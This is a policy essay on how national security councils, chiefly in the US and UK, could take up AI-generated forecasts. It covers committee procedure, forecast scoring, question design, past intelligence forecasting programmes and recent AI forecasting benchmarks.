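# Redesigning government decision-making for AI-generated predictions: procedures, safeguards and accountability in national security institutions

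## How national security councils decide, and what a forecast is

A national security council is a standing body in which a head of government meets the ministers and officials responsible for diplomacy, defence, intelligence and related matters. They meet to settle questions that no department can settle alone. The United States created the best-known council in 1947, and Britain has had one since 2010. Committees of officials below the council prepare papers and narrow the choices. In Washington, this hierarchy of committees is called the interagency process.

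National security councils have always relied on predictions, usually a sentence in an intelligence report or the opinion of somebody at the table. AI systems now supply two other kinds. Forecasts put a probability on an event that has not happened yet. Machine inferences are conclusions about a present or past fact that nobody has observed directly, such as what a ship is carrying. The best systems now roughly match skilled human forecasters on standard questions, and they answer in minutes, at any hour, for very little money. To fit these predictions into its procedures, a government needs some understanding of how its committees work and what the probabilities mean.

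### One issue, four levels

What the United States should do if Iran closes the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for the Persian Gulf's oil, became a real question in 2026. *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), a memorandum that Donald Trump signed on the first day of his second term, sets out the formal process for deciding such questions. Officials call the memorandum NSPM-1.

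Work starts in a Policy Coordination Committee, where a member of the National Security Council (NSC) staff chairs a meeting of assistant secretaries from the departments concerned. The committee produces an options paper, which for Hormuz might cover naval escorts, a release of oil reserves, sanctions and talks through a Gulf intermediary, with the drawbacks of each. After the meeting, the staff circulates a summary of conclusions. According to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Next National Security Council*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, this summary and the later decision memo best record how an interagency debate developed.

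The paper then goes to the Deputies Committee, which is made up of the departments' second-ranking officials and chaired by the principal deputy national security adviser. Departments comment beforehand on the agenda and the "read-ahead" papers. The deputies check that the analysis is sound, decide what they can, and send the rest to a higher level. NSPM-1 requires the council's executive secretary to record their conclusions, the tasks they assign, and "what was not decided". A deputy who thinks the minutes are wrong has three business days to object in writing, and can appeal to the White House chief of staff.

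Cabinet members meet as the Principals Committee, which the national security adviser chairs. The committee reaches consensus only when every voting member present backs the same option or formally abstains, and the minutes must show the votes. A matter goes to the full council if the principals disagree on its substance or if any voting member thinks the president should see it. The president chairs that meeting, hears the options and decides, then instructs the departments by memorandum.

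The Director of National Intelligence, the CIA director and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff attend these top meetings as advisers without a vote. The people most likely to present a forecast can therefore discuss it but cannot block a decision if the voting members ignore it.

Former officials give good reasons for holding these discussions face to face rather than by email. One is that some problems need expertise that no single department holds. Gregory Treverton, who chaired the National Intelligence Council under Barack Obama, recalls in Defense One's *The National Security Council is missing in action* (2026) that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran needed people who knew the Middle East to work with people who knew fuel cycles and weapon design. Another reason is that departments disagree. Treverton tells of a friend at the Pentagon who, whenever a State Department counterpart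 arrived at the Deputies Committee, expected a request for a military solution to a geopolitical problem. The friend's joking stock answer was yes, but it would take 100,000 soldiers and $10 billion. In such exchanges, the department that would have to carry out an option tells the department that wants it what it would require. The Belfer Center at Harvard adds that working through these disputes at lower levels spares the president from having to do it.

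Meetings also commit people to the decision. Madeleine Albright, the former secretary of state, told the interviewers for the Center for American Progress' *Process Makes Perfect* that departments left out of a decision either do nothing or do something the president does not want. Kelly Adams-Smith, who managed the council's paper flow from 2011 to 2013, says that cabinet members who know their views reach the president have less reason to leak or bypass the system. Committees have drawbacks, including pressure for consensus, but a department that has openly argued its case and lost is easier to hold to the result.

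### Where the design came from

The council grew out of two wartime grievances. Adams-Smith writes that members of Congress believed better sharing of information might have prevented Pearl Harbor, and that they disliked how little Franklin Roosevelt had told others, including his own vice president, Harry Truman, who did not know about the atomic bomb project. The National Security Act of 1947, reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *The National Security Council* (2022), made the council responsible for advising the president on "the integration of domestic, foreign, and military policies". The act left the decision to the president and let him arrange the lower committees as he liked. For forty years, presidents arranged them in very different ways.

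The present hierarchy of committees dates from the presidency of George H. W. Bush. *The Purge* (Curlee, 2026) traces it to the Iran-contra scandal of the 1980s, in which Ronald Reagan's NSC staff had run covert operations themselves. The commission that investigated the scandal wanted the national security adviser to act as an honest broker among departments. Bush's adviser, Brent Scowcroft, built a committee structure around that role. The White House's *History of the National Security Council, 1947-1997* credits Bush with the Principals Committee, the Deputies Committee and eight coordinating committees beneath them. The Federation of American Scientists' list, *National Security Directives (NSD)*, dates the founding directive to 30 January 1989.

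The deputies held their first numbered meeting on 8 February 1989, on Afghanistan, according to the George Bush Presidential Library's *Records of the National Security Council (George H. W. Bush Administration)*. The full council met on the same subject two days later, and Bush issued a directive on Afghan policy on 13 February. Titles and dates are weak evidence, but they suggest that the issue moved from the deputies to the president in five days. The last Soviet troops were due to leave Afghanistan on 15 February, and because that date had been public for months, officials could work back from it.

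Britain divides the work differently. David Cameron set up its National Security Council in 2010 as a Cabinet committee chaired by the prime minister, and a committee of senior officials under the national security adviser prepares its business. The Joint Intelligence Committee dates from 1936. Its members are the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials from the Foreign Office, the Ministry of Defence and other policy departments, and they agree a written assessment of what is happening and what may come next. Policy departments therefore help settle the intelligence assessment before ministers debate how to respond. In the United States, the intelligence agencies coordinate their estimates among themselves and bring them to the policy committees as advice. An AI-generated forecast meant for British ministers would have an obvious checkpoint in the Joint Intelligence Committee,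 while in Washington it could come in through an intelligence agency, a department or a White House aide.

### The American process in 2025 and 2026

How much of the ladder still operates in Washington is disputed. By Curlee's account, the White House told 160 career officials on loan to the council to clear their desks on 22 January 2025. Curlee was the council's acting senior director for intelligence programmes and lost that post in April 2025, which may have influenced this account. The larger reorganisation came in May. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), Trump and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and by then also acting national security adviser, set out to cut a staff of 350 by about half and move many of its powers to the State and Defense departments. Curtis (2026) reported in *Sec. of State Marco Rubio Is Officially Trump's National Security Advisor* that Rubio officially became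 national security adviser in September 2026.

Published figures for the remaining National Security Council staff vary widely. Treverton gives around 150 people, while Curlee and NOTUS's *Trump Is Operating With a Diminished National Security Council* count fewer than 50 policy experts in June 2025. They are probably counting different things, since some totals include the Situation Room, records and administrative staff. Curlee's more telling claim is that regular coordination among assistant secretaries stopped early in 2025 and never resumed. If so, the process has lost its lowest level, where options papers begin.

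On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran. The Irish Times' *US attack on Iran shows Donald Trump's preference for instinct over strategy* (2026) reports that Trump discussed the decision with Rubio, the vice president, the CIA director, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of Central Command. Critics object that input from below that level was missing. Ynet's *How Trump's gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026), drawing on a CNN investigation, says military planners were shut out of the prewar talks and then had to move forces to the region in a hurry. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz. Curlee cites CNN's finding that the agencies' analysis and forecasts were "secondary considerations" in the planning, and notes that the State Department urged Americans to leave the region only two days after the strikes began. Joe Kent,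 a former head of the National Counterterrorism Center, said that many key officials never got to give Trump their opinion. The White House press secretary replied that Trump actively seeks the views of everyone in the room. Mail.ru's *NBC News*, a Russian summary of the American network's reporting, carries both statements.

The Trump administration has a case for a smaller National Security Council (NSC), and it made most of it before the war. Officials told Axios that layers of committees slowed decisions and bred jargon. They cited Syria as an example of a faster approach. Trump announced the end of sanctions, and cabinet members told their deputies to carry it out, without waiting for policy papers from lower-level staff. The officials also argued that a heavy process suits divided cabinets, whereas this one gets along. Alexander Gray, the council's chief of staff in Trump's first term,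 told NOTUS that its job is to coordinate, which "doesn't require this huge staff". Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in that term, wrote that the staff could shrink to 60 people, according to The Daily Signal's *Inside Trump's Shake-Up of the National Security Council*. Similar complaints came from within the Obama administration, where two defence secretaries accused the NSC of micromanaging and staff joked about "death by Situation Room meeting".

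Even some critics grant that a small circle moves faster, but it seems to neglect routine planning for consequences, such as those for tankers, evacuation flights and allies. Still, nobody can show that a full ladder of committees would have changed the outcome. The Joint Chiefs had warned Trump that Iran might close the strait, and an analysis in Just Security attributes the failure to the president's decisions rather than the intelligence. Stephen Hadley, who served as George W. Bush's national security adviser, concluded that "presidents get the national security process they deserve." Bush had about 200 policy staff when he invaded Iraq, but planning for the aftermath still failed, partly because his vice president and defence secretary bypassed the committees.

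Senior cabinet members still meet. On 2 October 2026 they spent hours at Camp David discussing Iran and Yemen, in a session that Axios, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump’s Top National Security Aides Meet Secretly* (2026), called "highly unusual". Rubio gives a different picture in IANS's *US planning security strategy 10 years ahead*, saying that the council brings officials together to plan six or nine months ahead, and in many cases five or ten years. A procedure for forecasts has to allow for decisions made through the full council hierarchy and those made by a few people around the president.

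### What a forecast is

Explaining the attack on Iran in March 2026, Trump said it was his opinion that the Iranians "were going to attack first". Nobody can score this prediction for accuracy, because it has no date or probability and doesn't specify what would count as an attack.

A forecast in the stricter sense gives the probability that a defined event will happen by a stated date. An example is an 80% probability that Iran will stop commercial tankers from passing through the Strait of Hormuz for at least seven days before 30 June. The number expresses a degree of belief. When forecasters use such numbers well, about four in five of the events they rate at 80% happen.

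Forecasters usually start with the base rate, which is how often such an event has happened in comparable cases. As an invented example, suppose that in 200 past years of serious tension between a coastal state and its rivals, a blockade followed in 10. The base rate is 5%, and a forecaster adjusts it up or down for evidence about the current case, such as minelayers leaving port. The base rate depends on which cases count as comparable, so two honest analysts can start from different numbers.

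Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and the same holds for other probabilities. Calibration cannot be judged from a single forecast. If an event given an 80% chance does not happen, the forecast may have been wrong, or it may have been sound, since such events should fail to happen about one time in five.

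The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, turns a record of forecasts into one figure. For each forecast, take the probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the difference:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

An 80% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If the event does not happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64. Lower scores are better, and squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten events an 80% chance and eight occur, the average score is 0.16. Someone who forecasts 50% for every event scores 0.25.

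Brier scores are easy to misread when events are rare. A forecaster who answered 5% in each of the 200 invented years above would be perfectly calibrated and would average 0.0475, which looks excellent, without ever having warned anybody. A Brier score therefore means little until someone compares it with the score from forecasting the base rate every time.

Intelligence agencies mostly express likelihood in words, and people can mean different odds by the same phrase. In 1951 American analysts judged a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran their office, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The American and British governments have since standardized the vocabulary, the Americans in Intelligence Community Directive 203 and the British in a "probability yardstick".

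| US directive | Range | British yardstick | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
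| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The American and British scales can attach different terms to the same probability. An event at 42% is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The British scale has gaps between its bands, so a machine forecast of 38% has no corresponding term. The American bands are wide enough to cover large changes in risk. A danger that triples from 6% to 18% remains "very unlikely". The American directive also has analysts keep likelihood separate from confidence, which concerns the quality of the evidence. An analyst can therefore judge an event very likely but have low confidence in that judgment. A bare percentage from a machine does not show how good the evidence behind it is.

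### What the machines produce

Statistical conflict models are the oldest of the machine forecasting tools. Researchers train them on years of data about past violence, politics, population and economics, and the models learn which patterns have preceded further violence. ViEWS, run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, estimates monthly deaths from armed conflict up to three years ahead, both for whole countries and for small squares of the map. Its forecasts are easy to score because their form and timetable are fixed, but a model of this kind can't answer one-off questions, such as whether a particular minister will resign by March.

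A language model can handle that question. The operator writes out the question, its deadline and the rule for settling it. The system searches for recent news and background, reasons in text about the base rate and the evidence, and returns a probability. Many systems repeat the process several times and average the answers. This flexibility makes language models interesting to a policy committee, whose questions rarely match those a dataset was built to answer. However, the written reasoning reads like an analyst's, and its fluency can lead readers to trust a forecast more than the system's record justifies.

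A machine inference estimates whether something is already true. Suppose a tanker switches off its transponder for two days and reappears sitting lower in the water. A system combines the gap, the draught and satellite images and concludes, at 85%, that the ship took on Iranian crude. The figure looks just like a forecast's, but waiting for a deadline will not settle it, while boarding the ship today might. An official who reads "85%" needs to know whether it is a forecast or an inference, because the sensible next step for an inference is often to go and check.

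### Periodic meetings, continuous numbers

These committees meet to discuss papers that departments wrote days earlier. Some deputies have met daily in wartime, but on most subjects weeks can pass between meetings. A language model can redo its forecast every hour, so the figure in the read-ahead may be out of date when the meeting opens. A member who has a newer forecast on a phone will then be using a different figure from everyone else.

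The record of a meeting is also in words, not numbers. The CSIS essay, written for the incoming administration in the winter of 2024–25, criticized the council for still relying on Word documents and PowerPoint attachments. A summary of conclusions can record that the deputies were worried about Hormuz, but it has no natural place to record that they acted at a probability of 30% and would not have acted at 15%.

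Timing is the hardest part, because agendas fill up with events such as a missile test, a coup or an upcoming summit. A forecast is most useful before there is any event, when it is also easiest to put off. Suppose the chance of a blockade seven months away has risen from 12% to 20% in three weeks. A shipping insurer would act on that change. Under NSPM-1, it reaches the deputies only if the chair puts it on the agenda, and only voting members have a formal right to propose an item. The deputy director of national intelligence, whose office would be most likely to hold the forecast, is not a voting member.

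## Turning policy questions into questions a forecast can answer

A forecasting office does best to start from a decision that an official has to make and write its questions around it. A forecast that a deputy commissioned for a particular meeting already belongs in the read-ahead papers, whereas officials may not have room on a crowded agenda for one that nobody requested. Between 2010 and 2020, the American intelligence agencies paid for two large forecasting programmes that mostly skipped this step. Their forecasts were often good, but hardly any intelligence reports cited them.

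### From a worry to a list of questions

Suppose that on 1 March a deputy asks, "Is country X becoming unstable?" A forecast cannot answer this question as worded, because "unstable" could mean anything from a bread riot to a civil war.

The office first asks what the deputy will have to decide, and when. On 15 May, the Deputies Committee must decide whether to release a $300 million payment to X's treasury, hold it back or pay it in monthly instalments. The State Department must also decide whether to bring home the families of embassy staff, which takes 30 days. The office writes both decisions into the commission, with the name of the official who wants the answer. If the deputy can't name any decision, an ordinary written assessment would probably be more useful.

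The next word to clarify is "unstable". When asked what it means, the deputy says they are worried that the president might lose power, that fighting might reach the capital, and that X might stop paying its debts. These events have different causes and warning signs, so each gets its own question.

| Worry | Question | Resolution criteria |
|---|---|---|
| The president falls | Will X's president leave office between 1 June and 30 November, other than after a scheduled election? | Resignation, removal or 14 straight days in exile counts. Natural death does not. Two named news agencies must report it. |
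| Fighting reaches the capital | Will political violence kill at least 100 people in the capital between 15 April and 30 June? | The death count that ACLED, a non-profit that tracks political violence, shows on 31 July. |
| X defaults | Will X miss a payment on its foreign bonds between 1 June and 30 November? | The payment is still outstanding when the grace period ends. |

Most of the effort goes into the last column. Researchers who tested the American agencies' forecasts a decade ago illustrated the problem with a fictional report warning that a country was "more at risk of widespread internal violence". They turned it into a question about whether two groups would have a "lethal confrontation" before 1 January 2014, defined as one that killed at least 100 people within a week, including at least 10 on each side. The rules defined "before" a date as up to the last second of the previous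 day, Eastern Time. Government reviewers who were not forecasting checked the definitions, but two of the 105 questions still proved impossible to settle.

An easy precaution is to give each draft question to two people who had no part in writing it, along with some awkward cases. For instance, X's president might fly abroad for surgery while a general signs decrees. If the two readers disagree on how the question should be answered in that case, the wording needs more work.

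On 15 May nobody will know whether the president will last until November. The office therefore adds leading indicators, which are short-dated questions that settle before the meeting and could change the main forecast. One might be whether the army pays its April salaries more than ten days late. Say the forecasters give the president a 20% chance of falling and put the chance of late salaries at 25%. If the salaries are late they would raise the main forecast to 50%, and if they arrive on time they would lower it to 10%. The figures fit together:

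0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%

The army's payroll is clearly worth watching, but a cabinet reshuffle that would move the forecast only to 19% or 21% is not, even if it is easy to observe. Forecasters call this test the value of information.

The deputies also want to know what their own choice might do, so the office writes one conditional question for each option. If the United States releases the full payment by 31 May, how likely is the president to fall by 30 November? The office asks the same question about holding the money and about paying in instalments. Suppose the answers are 16%, 32% and 20%. The forecasters can check these against their main forecast by estimating what the deputies will do. If they think release is 60% likely and the other two options 20% each, the weighted average is 20%, which matches the main forecast.

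Holding the money may double the danger, but the forecasts alone don't show this, because the forecasters may have reasoned that a government which held the money back must have seen alarming intelligence about X. Question writers can reduce this problem by specifying the reason for the choice, such as an audit dispute that was already public on 1 March. The deputies will also pick only one option, so two of the three forecasts will never be scored, which makes it hard to test an AI system's skill at conditional questions.

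On 12 May the deputies receive a single page with the forecasts, the result of the salary question, the reasons behind each number and the developments that would change it. The evacuation forecast went to the State Department a month earlier because the department's decision could not wait.

Language models can do much of the question drafting. According to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, an October 2026 AFP report in The Straits Times, the most advanced forecasting systems now write their own questions as well as answering them. An office could ask for fifty candidate questions and keep six. People who know what the deputies are deciding still need to choose those six, because a system can't select questions for a decision that nobody has described to it.

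### How questions go wrong

Readers tend not to notice when they interpret a vague term differently from one another. In the American test, experienced analysts read intelligence reports and estimated the probability that each report implied for a given event. At least two analysts gave estimates for 83 of the questions, and on 22 of those the estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more. One deputy could expect a coup and another expect none, and both could quote the same paper on X in support.

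Offices also drift towards questions that are easy to write and settle. A question about X's exchange rate on 30 June would be both, but it would be of no use to the deputies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a policy memo written for the administration that took office in 2025, says that the government's earlier forecasting tournaments posed many questions in quick succession, and that their organisers favoured simple, data-driven ones at the expense of policy relevance. In *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022), a national security official similarly complained that forecasting tools made intelligence "more accurate rather than more useful".

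The memo's remedy is to have decision-makers help write the questions and to give them a simple, formal way to request a forecast. Some officials interviewed by Samotin and colleagues wanted questions to come from National Security Council taskings or the published National Security Strategy. Another suggested mixing general and specific questions, which seems sensible because a list of narrow questions can miss the development that matters.

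A less obvious fault is setting the wrong deadline. A question about X's president can run past 15 May, because the payment would take months to have any effect, but evidence that might change the deputies' minds has to arrive before they meet. The period a question covers also has to fit the decision. A 20% risk over six months is a little under 4% a month if spread evenly, but nearly all of it might fall in June. The State Department can't tell from the six-month figure whether families are safe this spring, so the question about violence in the capital covers a shorter period.

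### What the earlier programmes found

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, ran a public forecasting tournament called Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE). Research teams recruited volunteers to estimate probabilities on geopolitical questions, then competed to combine those estimates most accurately. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It trained its forecasters to use base rates and resist common biases, put them into teams, and gave extra weight to the forecasts of those with the best records, whom it called superforecasters.

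fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of more than 100 books and articles, cites a study in which untrained forecasters were 36% more accurate than random guessing and those with an hour's training were 41% more accurate. Teams did better still when members took part as equals, but lost that advantage when decisions came from the top. For the same reason, an interagency committee is a poor place to produce a forecast, though it may be a good place to use one.

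*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the evidence, calls it a common misconception that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. The figure comes from comparing the project's best method of combining forecasts with the intelligence agencies' own prediction market, and part of the gap was due to the method of combination. The result is good evidence for weighting forecasters by their records, but much weaker evidence that talented amateurs know more than analysts with security clearances.

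IARPA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence opened that market, the agencies' other experiment, on a classified network in 2010. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents on a one-dollar contract implies a probability of about 60%. The agencies used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. Samotin and colleagues report that 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts.

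The claim that the market beat ordinary intelligence analysis depends on the American test already described. Its researchers drew 99 usable questions from 41 intelligence reports issued between October 2012 and May 2014. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so the comparison used probabilities that the five readers had inferred from them. On average, the market's probabilities differed from the outcome by 30 percentage points and the reports' by 42. Fresher news explained little of the gap, because the reports' average error fell only to 39 points when readers allowed for recent events. Both were poorly calibrated. For example, only four of the 15 events that the market rated around 70% likely happened.

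A later reanalysis of the same data gives good reason to doubt the comparison. The five readers had written down their own forecasts before they opened the reports. Readers whose own forecasts were less accurate also extracted less accurate forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across the five. Their own forecasts, made alone, were about as accurate as the market's. The comparison may therefore reflect the readers' forecasting skill more than the quality of the reports. Samotin and colleagues treat the market's advantage as established, which seems too generous. A fair trial would have asked the analysts and the market's traders for numerical forecasts on the same questions from the start.

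IARPA later ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which combined human forecasters with machine methods. The evidence on such combinations is mixed. fp21 describes an experiment, from a competition sponsored by the intelligence community, in which statistical forecasts improved the accuracy of only some of the people who saw them. In an IARPA competition, the models made extreme and unhelpful predictions on some topics because the data were poor. In two other studies, however, the simple average of a statistical forecast and an expert's adjusted version of it was more accurate than either one alone.

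Britain's intelligence community has its own crowd-forecasting programme, Cosmic Bazaar. Samotin and colleagues suggest studying it to learn how a different design affects use. The programme has no published record of its accuracy or its readers, so researchers can't yet conclude much about either.

### Why the forecasts went unread

One official estimated that the American market's forecasts appeared in only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports over its ten years. None of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to put ACE-style poll results into a finished report. The agencies did give their analysts the Good Judgment Project's training course.

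The market never found a permanent owner, which one official attributed to responsibility being shared too widely. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates, took it on and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a mature system was outside a research agency's mandate, and the money ran out in 2020.

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had produced or used intelligence and asked how a forecasting programme could continue after its research phase. They grouped the answers by the obstacle each implied.

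| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, including analysts' lack of incentives | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in numerical forecasts | 56% |
| Ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Distrust of unfamiliar methods | 8% |

These opinions come from a small group, most of whom the researchers found through earlier forecasting projects. They probably liked forecasting more than their colleagues did, which makes their account of its failure more persuasive. An analyst who never used the platforms had thought they were for bored people without "an actual job". Another official suspected that middle managers feared a permanent record of their mistakes.

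The lack of interest had a reasonable basis. A former official argued that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%. She is surely right about some decisions, and the office should identify them when a forecast is commissioned by asking the deputy what probability would change the decision. If no plausible probability would, the forecast is unnecessary. Otherwise, the conversation can lead to a formal trigger.

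The forecasts also came without reasons, because prediction markets produce a price and neither American programme systematically gathered the arguments behind its numbers. One official said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the logic behind it, and others wanted any published forecast to come with its evidence, its track record and a description of who took part. But only two of the 25 interviewees blamed distrust of the method for the neglect of the forecasts, so opacity alone does not explain it.

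The American test offers some support for them. In 37 cases, analysts who had read a report moved their own forecast in the opposite direction from the one the report implied, and in 32 of those cases they became more accurate. They had apparently learned something from the explanation while rejecting the conclusion. The number of cases is small, but the result is a reason to send the deputies both a probability and an argument.

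Even a good, well-reasoned forecast had no regular route to a decision-maker. It sat on a separate platform, and analysts found it awkward to cite under the rules for documenting finished estimates. One official said such forecasts would "stay in the stack" of things policymakers mean to read but rarely do. Interviewees thought a senior supporter could change this by asking to see the forecasts, and one suggested including some in the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary.

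Sixty percent of the interviewees supported requiring analysts to mention a relevant crowd forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Opponents predicted that analysts would resent the requirement and treat it as a formality. Limiting it to forecasts that an official has commissioned would address much of that objection, because the official would be expecting the explanation.

Language models help supply reasons for forecasts and produce answers faster, but they don't give analysts a motive to use the result. In an experiment that fp21 reports, forecasters with national security experience were more likely than others to ignore an algorithm's advice, and ended up less accurate than the non-experts who received it.

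### Who does this work now

The nearest American successor to those programmes is outside government, at the research organisation RAND, whose forecasting initiative runs a platform called INFER. The platform combines forecasts from people inside and outside government. The initiative's *About INFER* lists the intelligence agencies and the Defense and State departments among the bodies it supports, and says it helps officials break large issues into parts they can monitor. RAND (2025) promises "detailed rationales" along with the probabilities.

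The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Snapshot Report Archive* gives some idea of the format. It lists monthly regional reports from the summer of 2023, and alerts for questions on which the consensus had moved sharply, such as protests in Lebanon. The alerts used forecasters' reasons and recent news to explain each change. A busy official could use that format, but it is harder to establish whether the reports or alerts changed any decisions.

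RAND's newer method, Integrated Strategic Forecasting, described in a joint paper with the forecasting platform Metaculus, combines scenarios with probabilities. Project staff and the officials concerned agree on a topic, then write several scenarios for how it might develop. They break each scenario into the forces driving it and the signals that would show it happening. The most informative signals become forecast questions. The team uses the answers to update the scenarios, and revises them when events surprise it. Briefings to policymakers are timed to the planning calendar. This process would suit Country X well, though a deputy with ten weeks might prefer the shorter version.

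In May 2026 The Economist asked RAND whether its AI forecasting system, built on this method, predicted a popular uprising in Iran. The system put the chance of regime collapse or replacement by the end of the year at 20%, which the magazine thought was higher than many experts would estimate. The system had no classified intelligence. Anthony Vassalo, RAND's head of prediction technology, calls it "the better crystal ball", though he said people had not vetted its inputs and outputs, a customary step for forecasts that government agencies commission.

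The wording deserves as much caution as the number. An uprising can fail, and a regime can fall to a palace coup without an uprising, so the forecast answers a different question from the one the magazine asked. Before acting on the 20%, a deputy would also need to know whether a new leader under the same constitution counts as replacement, and the article gives no rule for deciding that. The subject is also among the hardest to forecast. Corrado Scognamillo of the UN Development Programme's crisis-risk unit told The Economist that his team finds three public conflict models useful once a conflict has begun, but considers all models unreliable at predicting new ones.

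Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in the RAND paper *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, recommend adding forecasting to the structured techniques that analysts already use, such as scenario planning and red teams, which argue an adversary's side. They present forecasting as a complement to those techniques, which may reassure analysts who fear that it is a replacement. On country X, an analyst could use a red team to imagine how the army might move against the president, then ask whether each early step will happen by a given date.

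The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute propose a much larger plan in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025). The American and British governments would first build shared, consistent data on geopolitical events. They would then develop a suite of models whose outputs analysts would compare as data points, without treating any of them as finished intelligence. Finally, they would build a single simulation and run it thousands of times to show how conflicts might break out. The plan would be expensive. Working with allies would spread the cost but slow agreement on rules, and hiring companies would save development money but give the governments less control.

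Their case for better data is strong, but the simulation seems far off. It would need information on leaders' intentions, which the report says are hard to deduce even from high-quality secret intelligence. Governments also don't have to finish the data work before they commission forecasts. Balakrishnan and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. The Straits Times reports that by September 2026 two AI models had taken the top places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition open to people and machines. Forecasting in a competition is easier than warning of a war, but those systems can already attempt the questions about country X.

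The same article says that Mantic, a start-up that builds forecasting systems, "has also worked for the British government". It does not name the department, describe the subject or result of the work, or say whether any minister saw a forecast.

### Where to put the office

A forecasting office could sit inside an intelligence agency, on the council's staff or outside government. Each location has a serious weakness.

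| Location | Access to secrets | Independence | Likely use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency | Best | Some distance from policy departments, but pressure from analysts whose judgments it contradicts | Easy entry to intelligence reports, weaker link to decisions |
| Council staff | Good if agencies share | Weakest, since it forecasts the results of its own superiors' policies | Closest to the agenda, but vulnerable to each change of leadership |
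| Outside government | Usually little | Best for wording and scoring, though contracts create pressure | Poor unless an official commissions the work |

Ten of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed said the Office of the Director of National Intelligence should own a future programme, and eight chose the National Intelligence Council. Samotin and colleagues favour the director's office because the council had already given up the market once, and they would prefer the office to have a new unit for tools that all the agencies share. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the director's office hire a federally funded research centre (a non-profit body that does long-term work for the government) and involve officials from the NSC and the departments in writing its questions.

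Access to classified information may improve forecasts less than officials assume. In the research that fp21 reviews, people with such access forecast no better than outsiders. That finding probably applies more to elections and protests than to a missile test that only a satellite would reveal. Of the 18 interviewees who gave a view on classification, nine preferred an unclassified platform, six wanted both kinds and three wanted only a classified one.

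The questions can be the more sensitive part. If the office asks an outside company how likely X's president is to lose power should Washington withhold $300 million, the company learns that Washington is considering withholding the money. The office could send outside companies questions about X and keep questions about Washington's own options on a classified system.

Splitting the work would avoid the main weaknesses of each arrangement. Two or three people on the council's staff could take requests for forecasts, agree the wording of the questions and get the forecasts into the read-ahead papers. The intelligence agencies could run the classified forecasts. An outside body could decide how the questions turned out and score the forecasts, for as many questions as secrecy allows, so that neither the agencies nor the White House judges its own work. After the 2025 cuts, even two or three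 posts on the American council's staff may be hard to find or keep. The fallback would be a desk under the Director of National Intelligence with a named contact at the council. In Britain the desk could serve the Joint Intelligence Committee, since the departments that would request the forecasts already sit on it.

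## Testing a forecasting system before relying on it

Before the office sends the deputies an AI system's forecasts about country X, it needs to know how accurate the system is on similar questions. The comparisons in which AI systems matched skilled people in 2026 were mostly about events only weeks or months away, and wars are too rare to make up much of any question set. Governments therefore still have to test a system on their own questions.

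### How accurate the systems are

The Forecasting Research Institute made one claim of parity in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench is the institute's ongoing test of AI forecasters, with 500 questions in each round. A program generates half of the questions from records such as share prices, economic statistics and ACLED's counts of political violence. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and more often require judgment about a one-off event. Nobody knows the outcomes when the entrants forecast, so no system can have memorized them.

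The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning. The institute compared its accuracy with the superforecasters' and obtained a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of about 0.15. The test showed no clear difference in accuracy, but it doesn't prove that there is none.

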